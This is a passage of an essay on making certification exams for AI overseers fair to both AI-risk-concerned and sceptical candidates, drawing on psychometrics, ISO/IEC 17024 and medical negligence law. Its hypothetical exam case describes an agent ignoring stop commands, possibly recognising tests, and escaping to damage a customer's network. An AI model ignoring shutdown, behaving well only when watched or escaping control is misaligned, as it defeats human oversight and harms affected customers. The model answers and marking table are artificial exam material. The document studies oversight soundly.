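The team assumes that the agent misread the message and describes no test of this explanation. The conclusion also goes well beyond the figures. If the agent carried on 10% of the time, the team would still see two or fewer such runs in 60 about 5% of the time. Finding no sabotage in 120 solutions is compatible with an underlying rate of 2.5%, even if the reviewers missed nothing. The report omits how the reviewers chose the 120 solutions and whether they could recognise a well-hidden fault. It also omits whether the 2 runs in which the agent carried on were among the 18 in which it suspected a test, which matters for judging how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

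A concerned candidate might write:

> I vote against release for now. The agent carried on twice after an order to stop. The team guesses that it misread the message, and they could check this by rewording the message and repeating the runs. I want to know whether the agent suspected a test in those two runs. If it behaves well mainly when it thinks someone is watching, its good record is worth little. Somebody should also plant faults in the code and count how many the reviewers catch. The best case for release is that an engineer approves every change, which limits the damage a badly behaved agent can do, and that customers meanwhile have to live with faults it could repair. I would vote for release if the reviewers caught nearly all the planted faults, and if the agent stopped in 300 runs with a clearer message and showed no sign of recognising a test.

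A sceptical candidate might write:

> I vote for release if customers get a separate switch that cuts the agent off, which the report doesn't mention. I don't believe this agent wants to keep running, and a misread message is the most likely cause, but nobody has tested that. A stop command that fails once in 30 attempts is a defect whatever the cause. I would ask how the team picked the 120 solutions and why it left 280 unread. The notes about testing matter too, because car makers have written software that detected emissions tests and cut emissions during them. An opponent would say that the engineers who approve changes will soon stop reading them carefully, and that an agent hiding its intentions would look just like this one until it mattered. I would change my vote if the agent kept running again after an unambiguous stop message.

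Both should pass. A different concerned candidate should not:

> I vote against. The agent disobeyed an order to stop, which shows it is trying to preserve itself. It knew it was in a test, so every good result here is worthless. We also don't know how many faults the reviewers missed. The case for release is that the company wants the money. More tests wouldn't help, because a deceptive agent would pass them.

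Nor should this sceptic:

> I vote for release. The agent misread a message twice, which is an ordinary fault, and the reviewers found no sabotage in 400 tasks. The team should have told us how long it carried on. The notes about testing mean nothing, because a language model can't know anything. The case against release is that the agent might turn on us, as in the films. A program has no wishes, so no test could show that it resists being stopped.

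The examiner marks them as follows, and the pass mark is 12. An examiner from the opposing side marks the third row without knowing who wrote the answer.

| What the examiner marks | Maximum | Concerned, passes | Sceptical, passes | Concerned, fails | Sceptical, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates findings from assumptions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds relevant gaps (2 marks each) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
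| States the opposing case fairly | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Names evidence that would change the vote | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes consistently with the reasons given | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Votes for or against release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 17 | 18 | 5 | 4 |

The two candidates who fail both treat a belief as a finding. One infers a motive from two runs, and the sceptic rules out a motive before looking at the evidence. The sceptic also misreads the report, since the reviewers read 120 solutions, not 400.

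The row on changing one's vote is the least neutral. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's outlook may think that no test of behaviour could show a very capable agent to be safe, because it would behave well until it no longer had to. Anyone who holds this considered position can lose up to four marks. The examiner could reduce the problem by accepting other kinds of answer, such as a way to read the agent's plans directly from its network, or a flaw in the argument that it would hide them. A sceptic who thinks talk of machine motives is meaningless has less trouble, as long as the question is about this release and not about superintelligence, because she can still say what would make her call the stop command defective.

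### How one word skewed a test of open-mindedness

Whoever wrote this exam would probably think it fair. The psychologist Keith Stanovich thought the same about a questionnaire he and his colleagues used for years.

The questionnaire measures actively open-minded thinking, a disposition that another psychologist, Jonathan Baron, named in the 1980s. People with this disposition consider other opinions, take account of evidence against their own, and think before reaching a conclusion. Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale in 1997. Respondents rate statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), and disagreeing with that one raises their score. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that a later version predicted performance on 17 of the 20 parts of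 a test of rational thinking, even after controlling for cognitive ability. An examining body looking for a ready-made measure of good reasoning could easily choose this scale.

In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine statements about revising beliefs to its scale, for example "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Other researchers later built short versions of the scale and found that religious people scored low on them. The correlations between religiosity and scores ran from −.58 to −.70, while Stanovich's own studies had consistently found −.25 to −.40. Belief-revision statements made up 50% to 71% of the short versions, compared with 24% to 30% of Stanovich's versions.

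Stanovich and Maggie Toplak worked out why in 2019. A religious respondent who reads "beliefs" is likely to think of her faith, which she won't give up easily. A secular one may think of something trivial, such as preferring Pepsi to Coke, which makes it much easier for him to agree that he would revise his beliefs. In an experiment, Stanovich and Toplak found that the word "belief" affected very religious people differently and inflated the correlation.

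Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, replaced the word "belief" with "opinion" in an eight-item scale.

| Scale | Correlation with religious belief |
|---|---|
| Other researchers' short versions | −.58 to −.70 |
| Stanovich's longer versions | −.25 to −.40 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, with "belief" | −.42 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, with "opinion" | −.20 |

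In the last two rows, the share of the variation in scores associated with religious belief falls from about 18% to 4%. Pennycook and colleagues asked about beliefs in their first study and opinions in the next two, so some of the fall may be due to differences between the studies' participants, but Stanovich and Toplak's experiment found an effect in the same direction.

The mistake lasted about twenty years. The College Fix's *Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological sciences* quotes the 2019 paper's explanation that the problem never occurred to its authors, "perhaps because of our own secular biases". They admitted that they would have looked harder if religious people had appeared more open-minded. In Quillette's *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), Stanovich compared psychology's errors to those of a grocery shop whose checkout mistakes are mostly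 overcharges.

Even after the rewording, religious people still score somewhat lower and liberals higher. Stanovich and Toplak's *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, a newer survey of 682 American adults, used a 13-item scale without the word "belief" and still found a correlation of .356 between open-mindedness and liberal views. To see whether the scale was only measuring liberalism, they asked about claims that liberals tend to like. Liberals were more inclined to believe that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him (a correlation of .343), but people who scored high on open-mindedness were less inclined to (−.152). This is good evidence that the scale also measures something other than liberalism. But as Dolan (2026) points out in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology*, they chose only claims that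 would tempt liberals, and conservatives' blind spots need a separate test.

A questionnaire about AI could go wrong in the same way. The statement "I take a danger seriously even if it has never happened" seems to measure open-mindedness, but people concerned about AI risk will find it easier to agree with. "I don't accept a claim until someone has observed what it describes" seems to measure carefulness, but it favours sceptics. The word "evidence" in the exam case could also mislead, because a sceptic might take it to mean recorded incidents, while a concerned candidate might count a good argument. An examiner who wants candidates to consider only test results should use that term instead.

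Stanovich and Toplak found a more serious problem with the scale. People who score high on it are no better than others at avoiding myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already firmly believes, although avoiding it is close to the definition of open-mindedness. They suggest that people can set aside a hasty answer to a puzzle far more easily than a conviction. Someone who is fair-minded about one subject may also not be fair-minded about another. They conclude that a questionnaire can't measure myside bias, and that researchers have to give people evidence against a view they hold and see what they do with it. This supports using exam cases, provided the cases are about AI.

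### When the right answer is unwelcome

Convictions can also interfere with arithmetic. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of why the public keeps arguing about risks that scientists understand fairly well. One is that people reason too poorly to follow the science. The other is that they reason to protect their group's views, in which case being good with numbers might not help.

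Kahan and his colleagues gave Americans a small table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. Some people read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others read that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The obvious reading of the table was wrong. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that crime fell in 240 cities with a ban and rose in 80, while it fell in 90 cities without one and rose in 15. Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 86% of those without, so the table counts against the ban, even though crime fell in more cities that had one.

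Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. When the table was about handguns, liberals and conservatives read it differently, and Kahan and colleagues found the widest gap among the most numerate. They argued that people who are good at arithmetic use the skill selectively. For example, a liberal who likes the conclusion the 240 seems to support stops there, while a conservative who dislikes it keeps calculating.

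That result is alarming for anyone who wants to examine directors, but it has not replicated well. In 2021, Persson and colleagues published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, for which they had committed to a plan of analysis before they had the data. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy* lists it among four studies that did not find the effect, and adds a fifth, from 2023, that tried to meet criticisms of the earlier replications and did not find it either. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a version about immigration. They reported reproducing the effect, but not the striking part of the original, which was that the most numerate people were further apart than the rest. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, likewise found that people's politics affected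 how they read the data, but not that numeracy made this worse. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was close enough to the original to count as a replication.

An examining body has no good reason to think that numerate candidates are more biased than others, but it can't assume that they are less biased either. A candidate who gets the arithmetic right when she has no stake in the answer may still get it wrong when she dislikes the answer. The body can test for this by giving every candidate two equally difficult tables, one with a result that people worried about AI risk will dislike and one with a result that sceptics will dislike. A candidate who reads only the table with the agreeable result correctly loses marks.

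### Base rates and long arguments

Arithmetic has right answers, but there is no agreed answer to how far one should trust a long theoretical argument over base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project leaned different ways on this. Textbooks on reasoning recommend both starting from the historical record and considering unprecedented outcomes, but an examiner who gives marks for the first will favour the sceptics, and one who gives marks for the second will favour the concerned.

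Marking each habit of reasoning by its own rules makes the test somewhat fairer. Suppose a sceptic argues that none of the last 50 agents released has caused a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gives a 1 in 52 chance, or 1.9%, that the next one will. She would need about 830 releases without a catastrophe to reach 0.12% from the record alone. She probably has other reasons for her low estimate, such as how agents work or how companies contain them, and the examiner can fairly ask for them. He can also ask why she groups the next agent with the last 50 if it is more capable than any of them. He can ask the concerned candidate how sure she is of each step in her argument, and whether her doubts about one step should make her doubt the others.

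Both candidates could do this well and still reach very different estimates. The examiner then has to decide whether using the record well deserves as many marks as arguing well.

Equal marks seem reasonable for now, because the best available evidence doesn't favour either habit. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted near and distant events. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. On those, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did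 forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

The concerned could reply that the superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. On four measures, the superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. But underestimating how soon a system will win a mathematics medal is different from underestimating the chance that it will kill anyone, and four questions are very few. Sceptics could point out that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen.

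### The fluent candidate

A clever person could pass the exam and still be a poor overseer. She could learn to recite the other side's case, use a checklist to find three gaps, and name a plausible test that would change her mind, then approve a release because the chief executive is impatient. Research on open-mindedness partly supports this objection, since people who endorse the rules of good thinking apparently don't apply them to their own convictions any better than other people do.

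The exam is still useful even if some of the people who pass it turn out badly. A director who reads "120 of 400" as 400 in a quiet exam room will miss such things in a board pack too, and it is worth keeping her off the committee. We keep driving tests even though some people who pass them go on to drive badly.

Examiners can also make fluency less useful by questioning candidates aloud about their written answers and changing a fact halfway through to see whether the vote changes. One of the reports could have little wrong with it, so that a candidate who has memorised a list of gaps and finds them everywhere loses marks. This would penalise recklessly suspicious candidates as much as the checklist in the first exam penalises complacent ones.

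A test of conclusions would do no better, because a fluent candidate can supply the expected conclusion even more easily than a good argument. Her record in earlier jobs may be more informative, but only about some things. A director finds out within months whether a filter worked, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes how slowly forecasters of existential risk learn whether they were right.

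If the critic says she judged badly because she voted for a release that he would have delayed, he may only be restating the dispute between the concerned and the sceptics, and a neutral exam should let her pass. But suppose she told the examiners that two ignored stop commands would need an explanation, and a year later she approved an agent that had ignored five, without asking for one. Then people on both sides can check his complaint against the minutes.

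## How can an examination be checked for favouring one side?

Stanovich and his colleagues took about twenty years to notice how the word "belief" affected their scale. The people who write an examination for AI overseers could miss a similar problem, so they need checks that don't depend on their own sense of fairness. The checks need to start early, because a school of thought can shape an exam before anyone has written a question.

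### From the job to the questions

Work on a certification exam normally begins with a job analysis. Analysts interview people who do the job, watch them work and list their tasks. A larger group then rates how important each task is, and the ratings determine how many questions each task gets.

Suppose one task is "judge whether tests show that a model would accept being shut down". Concerned raters give it 5 out of 5, sceptics give it 2, and the analysts drop any task that averages less than 3. With eight concerned raters and two sceptics, the task averages 4.4 and stays. With the numbers reversed, it averages 2.6 and the examination won't cover it. The wording of the rating question matters too. Asking how often a task comes up will probably favour the sceptics, while asking how much harm a mistake could do will probably favour the concerned raters.

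Analysts can avoid some of this bias by recording what overseers already have to do. If a director's committee receives reports on shutdown tests, reading them is part of her job whatever she thinks of the danger. But the job is new, and the companies largely decide what goes into the reports.

The examining body then recruits experts to write the questions. It could reasonably define an expert as someone who has published on AI safety, or as someone with twenty years' experience with safety-critical software. The first definition will yield mostly people concerned about AI risk, while the second will yield more people who regard AI as one more engineered product.

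The writers can also build their views into the answers. Consider this multiple-choice question:

> A model kept running after a stop command in 2 of 60 runs. What is the most likely reason?
> (a) It misread the command. (b) It was trying to preserve itself.

Nothing in the question settles which explanation is right, so a writer who marks either answer as correct is grading by her own opinion. She could instead ask which further test would distinguish the two.

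### Setting the pass mark

Many certification bodies set their pass marks by the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of judges imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to do the job. Each judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each question. In many versions, the judges also revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at real candidates' results.

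Suppose an exam has 80 questions, and the judges' estimates for 70 of them average 0.7, which adds 49 marks to the pass mark. The other ten ask for terms from the AI safety literature. Concerned judges, who hear these terms every day, think a borderline candidate would have a 0.9 chance on each, which makes the pass mark 58. Sceptical judges say 0.4, which makes it 53. If the panel is made up of concerned judges, a sceptical candidate who doesn't know the terms therefore loses marks on the ten questions and also needs five more marks to pass than she would with a panel of sceptical judges. The body could easily find all ten questions by comparing the two sides' estimates before the exam.

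### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

A body that certifies people can seek accreditation under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17024. The International Organization for Standardization published the third edition in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). Bodies accredited under the 2012 edition have 36 months to switch to the new one, according to the International Accreditation Service, which assesses such bodies (IAS, 2026).

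The new edition defines bias, which the old one did not, as the "presence of any factors that can unfairly influence certification outcomes". It defines fairness as "equal opportunity for success", which a note explains as acting free from bias. Because these definitions are circular, they won't help an examiner decide whether a question about instrumental convergence is unfair. The note's list of biases to avoid is more useful. It covers gender, age, race, ethnicity, specific groups of people and "any other identified characteristic", which could include a candidate's view of AI risk, but only if somebody identifies it.

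The draft that ISO (2025) circulated before publication requires a body developing an exam to involve subject experts, carry out a job analysis, and fairly represent the parties with a significant interest "without any interest predominating". ISO (2012) had almost the same rule, and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, describes the core concepts of this part as unchanged in the final draft.

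These rules balance interests but not opinions. The draft's examples of interested parties include employers, trade associations, regulators, consumers and non-governmental organisations. A committee with a seat for each could still consist entirely of people who fear human extinction, or of people who think the idea absurd. The rule about experts requires no balance among them, so a body could comply with both rules and still recruit every question writer from one school of thought.

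Other rules in the draft give more protection. A body may not restrict certification to members of an association or group, so it could not require candidates to join an AI safety society. If it also offers training, it may not make its own course compulsory when an equivalent one exists elsewhere. This matters because a course that teaches one side's case easily sways newcomers. The body must also monitor whether examiners' judgements are fair, whereas the 2012 edition mentioned only their reliability.

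The draft also requires regular checks on the fairness of each examination. It suggests collecting statistics but doesn't prescribe a particular analysis. Many bodies seem to do little of this. IAS (2026) listed the faults its assessors found most often, and problems with examinations came first. Bodies often failed to analyse their examination results statistically, and could not always trace their questions back to the job analysis. Assessors also found committees without balanced representation. The list doesn't include the number of bodies that had these faults.

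### Losing marks for the wrong reason

*Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two other professional organisations, gives test developers in the United States a more precise vocabulary for unfair questions. It uses the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for differences in scores that come from something the test is not supposed to measure. A mathematics exam in difficult English, for instance, partly measures how well candidates read English. In the same way, an exam for overseers that uses one school's jargon can partly measure how well candidates know that jargon.

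AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, cover the fairness chapter of the standards' 2014 edition. They were presented by Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee behind that edition. One of the chapter's aims is to identify and remove irrelevant sources of performance. But an examining body that deletes every question on which sceptics do badly may also delete things that an overseer needs to know. The testing profession calls the opposite fault, removing too much, construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test leaves out important parts of what it should measure.

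### Comparing candidates with similar scores

Counting how many people on each side get a question right is no better than comparing pass rates, since one side may be more able. Suppose 80 of 100 concerned candidates and 20 of 100 sceptics score high on the exam. On a question about fault records, 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers are right, whichever side they are on. Then 70 concerned candidates and 40 sceptics answer correctly, but the question doesn't favour either side, because equally strong candidates are equally likely to get it right.

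Examiners therefore look for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of equal overall ability perform differently on the same question. They usually compare candidates with similar total scores, and a common method is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which two statisticians published in 1959 for research on the causes of disease. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, later adapted it to exams.

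Here are invented results for the question "Define instrumental convergence".

| Total score | Concerned, right | Concerned, wrong | Sceptics, right | Sceptics, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 |

Sceptics do worse by 30 percentage points at both levels (30% against 60%, and 60% against 90%). To combine the two rows, the examiner first multiplies, for each row, the number of concerned people who were right by the number of sceptics who were wrong, and divides by the number of people in the row. He then does the same with the concerned people who were wrong and the sceptics who were right.

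- Low scorers: 30 × 35 / 100 = 10.5, and 20 × 15 / 100 = 3
- High scorers: 45 × 20 / 100 = 9, and 5 × 30 / 100 = 1.5

The common odds ratio is the sum of the first results divided by the sum of the second: 19.5/4.5, or about 4.3. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here, a concerned candidate's odds of answering correctly are about 4.3 times those of a sceptic with a similar score.

ETS converts the ratio to its delta scale of question difficulty by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35. The result is about −3.4, and the minus sign means that the question is harder for the sceptics. ETS counts a difference as negligible if its size is below 1, and as large if its size is at least 1.5 and statistically distinguishable from 1, so this difference is large. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.3 to 8.3.

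A real analysis would use more than two score bands, because the sides may still differ in ability within a band as broad as "high". It would also need many candidates. With 40 people in the same proportions instead of 200, the interval would run from about 1 to 19, so even a question this lopsided might go undetected. If each of the accord's six signatories had four directors on its committee, there would be only 24 people to examine, so the body would need to try out its questions on volunteers.

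### When a flagged question should stay

The 4.3 shows that the question is harder for sceptics than their other answers would predict. The question may still be fair, because a director may need the term to read safety reports. Most of Field's respondents barely knew the term, but that doesn't affect whether a director needs it.

The body can at least find out whether the term or the idea causes the difficulty. It could give half the candidates, chosen at random, the original question and the other half this one:

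> Some researchers expect AI systems with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Explain their reasoning and give one objection to it.

If the gap between the sides disappears in the second version, the sceptics knew the idea but not its name. A glossary might then be enough, and the body should use the new wording. If the gap remains, more of the sceptics have probably never met the argument or can't explain it. The body then has to return to the job analysis and ask whether overseers need to understand the argument. The experts may disagree again, but they can now argue about one task instead of the whole examination.

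### A tilt that the method misses

Matching candidates on their total score works only if the total is a fair measure of ability. Suppose an exam has 80 equally hard questions and a pass mark of 58, and every question uses vocabulary that favours the concerned to the same degree. A concerned candidate gets 75% right, scores 60 and passes. An equally able sceptic gets 60% right, scores 48 and fails. The examiners can't see that the two are equally able, so they compare sceptics who score 48 with concerned candidates who score 48. In both groups, 60% of candidates get each question right, so every odds ratio is 1 and the exam looks fair.

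A tilted exam can also pass the check if only half of its questions are tilted. The sceptic now gets 24 of the 40 tilted questions right and 30 of the 40 neutral ones. She scores 54 and still fails, while the equally able concerned candidate still scores 60. The examiners compare her with concerned candidates who also score 54, and who get 27 of the 40 questions of each kind right.

| Questions | Sceptics scoring 54 | Concerned scoring 54 | Delta value found | Delta value for equally able people |
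|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tilted | 60% | 67.5% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| 40 neutral | 75% | 67.5% | +0.9 | 0 |

Half the questions have a large tilt, but the method rates the tilt of all 80 as negligible. It also makes the neutral questions look slightly unfair to the concerned. Examiners often refine the method by removing flagged questions from the total score and repeating the analysis, but that doesn't help here because no questions were flagged.

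### Finding a measure outside the exam

To detect this kind of bias, the body needs evidence of ability that doesn't come from the exam's questions. It could give candidates a safety report with ten planted faults, such as a wrong denominator, a test of an outdated version or a missing log, and count how many they find. People on both sides should first agree that each one is a fault. If, among candidates who find eight faults, the concerned ones average 60 on the exam and the sceptics average 54, the examiners have reason to suspect that the exam favours the concerned side.

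Even among candidates who find the same number of faults, a small gap in exam results between the two sides can appear without any bias. A test with ten faults measures ability only roughly, so if one side is abler on average, its members who find eight will probably be somewhat abler than the other side's members who find eight. The exam may also properly test things that finding faults does not, such as knowledge of what the law requires. Candidates' later records as overseers would cover more of the job, but the body would have to wait years for them and would have none for candidates who failed the exam.

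### Writing questions with both sides

Preventing bias is better than looking for it afterwards. A panel with members from both sides can read each question before candidates see it. For example, a religious colleague might have quickly told Stanovich what she thought of when she read "beliefs".

Members of such a panel shouldn't be able to veto a question simply by objecting to it. Sceptics could remove every question about loss of control, and members worried about AI risk could remove every question that treats AI as ordinary software, which would leave little about AI to test. A member who objects should have to explain what the question tests that the job doesn't require, and propose a better wording.

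The panel can also pair terms from the two literatures in the same question. A question might refer to "outer misalignment (a badly specified training objective)", so that a candidate who knows either name can answer. The panel could instead balance one side's jargon against the other's, for example by following a question on instrumental convergence with one on common-cause failure, an engineers' term for a single event that disables several safeguards. This could make the total scores fair between the two sides, but an accountant who knows neither vocabulary would lose marks on both questions, a problem that pairing the terms avoids.

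### Asking candidates what they believe

All of the statistical comparisons require the body to know which side each candidate is on. If asked, candidates may suspect that their answer will affect their result, and some will refuse to answer or give whatever answer seems safest. In the European Union, data protection law also restricts the use of information about political opinions and philosophical beliefs, which might include views on AI risk.

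False answers about which side candidates are on also hide bias. If a fifth of the candidates on each side in the worked example claimed to be on the other side, the odds ratio would fall from 4.3 to about 2.3. Honest answers can be hard to classify too. Many of Field's respondents agreed with statements from both camps, and Michael Jordan would presumably reject the question. A body that sorts everyone into two groups can compare those groups, but may not learn much about how the examination treats people in the middle.

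The examining body can make it easier for candidates to answer honestly by asking about their views only after it has issued the results, and by having a separate organisation hold the answers and report only totals. Examiners would then never see an individual's views. But candidates would have to trust this arrangement, and those who fear that the exam is biased against them have the least reason to trust it.

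Paid volunteers in a trial run have less reason to lie about their views, because no certificate depends on the result. The body could also avoid having to ask by choosing researchers who have already published their views. However, people who write about AI risk probably know their own side's vocabulary much better than most directors do, so a trial with them could show a larger gap between the sides than the real examination would.

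## How do courts judge professional competence when experts are divided?

A judge in a negligence trial has to reach a decision even when eminent doctors disagree about a patient's treatment, whereas an examining body can put off a disputed question until the two sides agree on a wording. English and American courts have found ways to decide such cases without settling which doctors are right, and some of these methods could work for AI overseers.

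### A responsible body of opinion

In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors use an electric current to cause a seizure, at Friern Hospital in London. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, used no manual restraint and did not warn him of the risks. The first session went well enough, but the second seizure fractured his pelvis on both sides, according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. (MDDUS is an organisation that defends doctors against such claims.)

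The case came to court in February 1957. Bolam's expert, a distinguished psychiatrist, called the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and testified that he always warned his patients. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* recounts that other experts thought the doctor had acted properly, and that one feared full details might drive a patient away. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if "a responsible body of medical men" with the same skills would regard what he did as proper. Hugh Johnson, a lawyer at the firm Stewarts, quotes this direction and considers it still good law. McNair added that a body of contrary opinion does not make a doctor negligent. The jury found for the hospital.

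Lawyers now widely accept the Bolam test for every profession, according to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. Suppose a tribunal applied it to AI overseers. A sceptical overseer approves an agent after 200 clean test runs, and it later escapes and damages a customer's network. A concerned overseer at another company insists on 460 runs, and the delay costs the company a large contract. Under the Bolam test, neither overseer was negligent if responsible evaluators accept each practice. A Delaware court would give a company director much more latitude, since it seldom second-guesses business decisions made in good faith.

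The test protects a specific practice, though, not a general outlook. A sceptic who approved the agent after 50 runs could not defend herself by pointing out that LeCun also dismisses the risk of extinction. She would have to find responsible evaluators who consider 50 runs enough. Similarly, a concerned overseer who blocked every release without reading the reports could not rely on Hinton's reputation.

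### When the whole profession may be wrong

The main criticism of the Bolam test is that it lets a profession set its own standard. If every hospital skips the same precaution, each can defend itself by citing the others' practice. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (*Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, 1995) argues that judges had become too deferential and should firmly take back the power to decide what a doctor owes a patient.

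This criticism would be even stronger for AI. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they pay many of the people who evaluate those models. If these companies all settled on 50 test runs, an overseer could soon show that the practice was standard, even though the experts supporting it might be trying to keep their clients rather than giving a responsible opinion.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, partly answered this question in 1997 in a case about Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with croup. He went home from hospital on 15 January 1984 but returned the next day with more trouble breathing. On the 17th he twice turned pale and breathed noisily, but seemed well after each episode. A nurse called the senior registrar, Janet Horn, who never came. The boy then stopped breathing and his heart stopped, which left him with severe brain damage. PolyU's *Bolitho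 v City and Hackney Health Authority 1997 (House of Lords)* gives a fuller account of his admission.

The hospital admitted that Horn should have come, but argued that her absence made no difference because she would not have intubated him (put a tube into his windpipe) anyway. The court therefore had to decide whether a competent doctor could have chosen not to intubate him, and the experts disagreed.

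In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that the support of a body of experts does not always protect a doctor. A judge may reject the experts' opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis, and will want to know that they weighed risks against benefits where the question required it. He expected such rejections to be rare, and he accepted the experts' opinion in this case. Intubation is a major, invasive procedure with its own risks, and the hospital's experts could give reasons for not using it on a child who had recovered twice. Although the ruling made the law stricter, the family's claim failed at trial, on appeal and in the House of Lords, as Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* notes.

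Sooriakumaran (2008), a surgeon writing for other doctors, saw the decision as a shift away from Bolam that would affect all future negligence claims. That seems too strong, because judges expect to use this power rarely. But the change gives experts a reason to explain their reasoning, since distinguished names alone may no longer be enough.

A logic test would catch errors on both sides of the AI dispute. A sceptic would fail it by inferring from 50 clean runs that the engineers had fixed the fault, because an unrepaired fault would produce the same result about 47% of the time. A concerned overseer would also fail by inferring from two ignored stop commands that an agent wants to survive, since a misread message would explain them just as well. But the test would not settle the main dispute, because a judge could follow either side's argument without finding a contradiction. LeCun expects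 engineers to learn from failures as they did with jets, while Hinton expects no second attempt if AI takes over.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court later ruled that professional opinion, the test used in *Bolam*, doesn't determine which risks a doctor must disclose. A doctor has to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think important, so Bolam's complaint that he wasn't warned would have a better chance today. An AI evaluator is in a similar position when she reports to a board. She is the expert on how often an agent escapes, but if she leaves out an escape rate of 1.5% because she considers escapes harmless, she is making a decision that belongs to the board.

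### How many experts make a school?

McNair did not specify how large a responsible body must be. American courts have had to consider this because many states recognise a "two schools of thought" defence, under which a jury may not choose between two accepted treatments.

In November 1979 John Chidester operated on Billy Jones's leg and used a tourniquet to keep the area free of blood. Afterward Jones had nerve damage and drop foot, which makes it hard to lift the front of the foot. At the trial in 1988, Jones's experts condemned Chidester's use of the tourniquet and Chidester's experts approved of it. The judge told the jury that a surgeon isn't liable for choosing a treatment that a "reputable and respected" body of experts supports, and the jury found for Chidester.

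In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial. Justice Papadakos reasoned that because the defence defeats a claim completely, the support of a small minority, however respectable, should not be enough to establish it. A school of thought needs the support of "a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the doctor's field, though not a majority. The court declined to name a figure. The doctor must call an expert who gives factual reasons for thinking the number is considerable, and the jury decides whether to believe the expert.

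Two justices wrote separately. Justice Zappala agreed with the new trial but thought the judge, never the jury, should decide whether two schools exist. Justice McDermott added that a lone expert can't turn his own belief into a school. Under an opinion in *Gala v. Hamilton*, a 1998 case in the same court, one person's writings are likewise inadequate if nobody has adopted them. Other states are more accepting of minority schools. As Papadakos acknowledged, most of the states he reviewed consider only the quality of a school's supporters, and courts in Arizona, Florida and Washington have accepted a "respectable minority".

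Both the concerned and the sceptics include many respected machine-learning researchers, so both would probably qualify in Pennsylvania. But the count depends on which field the court considers. There may be too few sceptics in AI safety, and too few concerned experts in safety-critical engineering. The count also depends on the survey question. About 760 people in the AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, but only about 120 in the larger UCL survey named existential risk as a worry. A lawyer for either side could find a survey that made the other look like a small minority.

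The Pennsylvania rule might be more useful for deciding which claims overseers must study. An examining body could include any claim that a considerable number of recognised professionals hold, without endorsing it. The claim that humans could lose control of AI would qualify, and so would the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. However, the rule is slow to admit new ideas, and twenty years ago it would probably have excluded the first of these claims.

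### Method and conclusion in American courts

Negligence rules determine when a professional is liable, but before a jury hears from an expert, an American federal judge must decide whether the testimony is good enough to admit. The Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court’s Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony* explains that some federal courts used to ask whether the expert's method had won "general acceptance" in the field. Applied strictly, that test would have excluded every expert's forecast about AI catastrophe.

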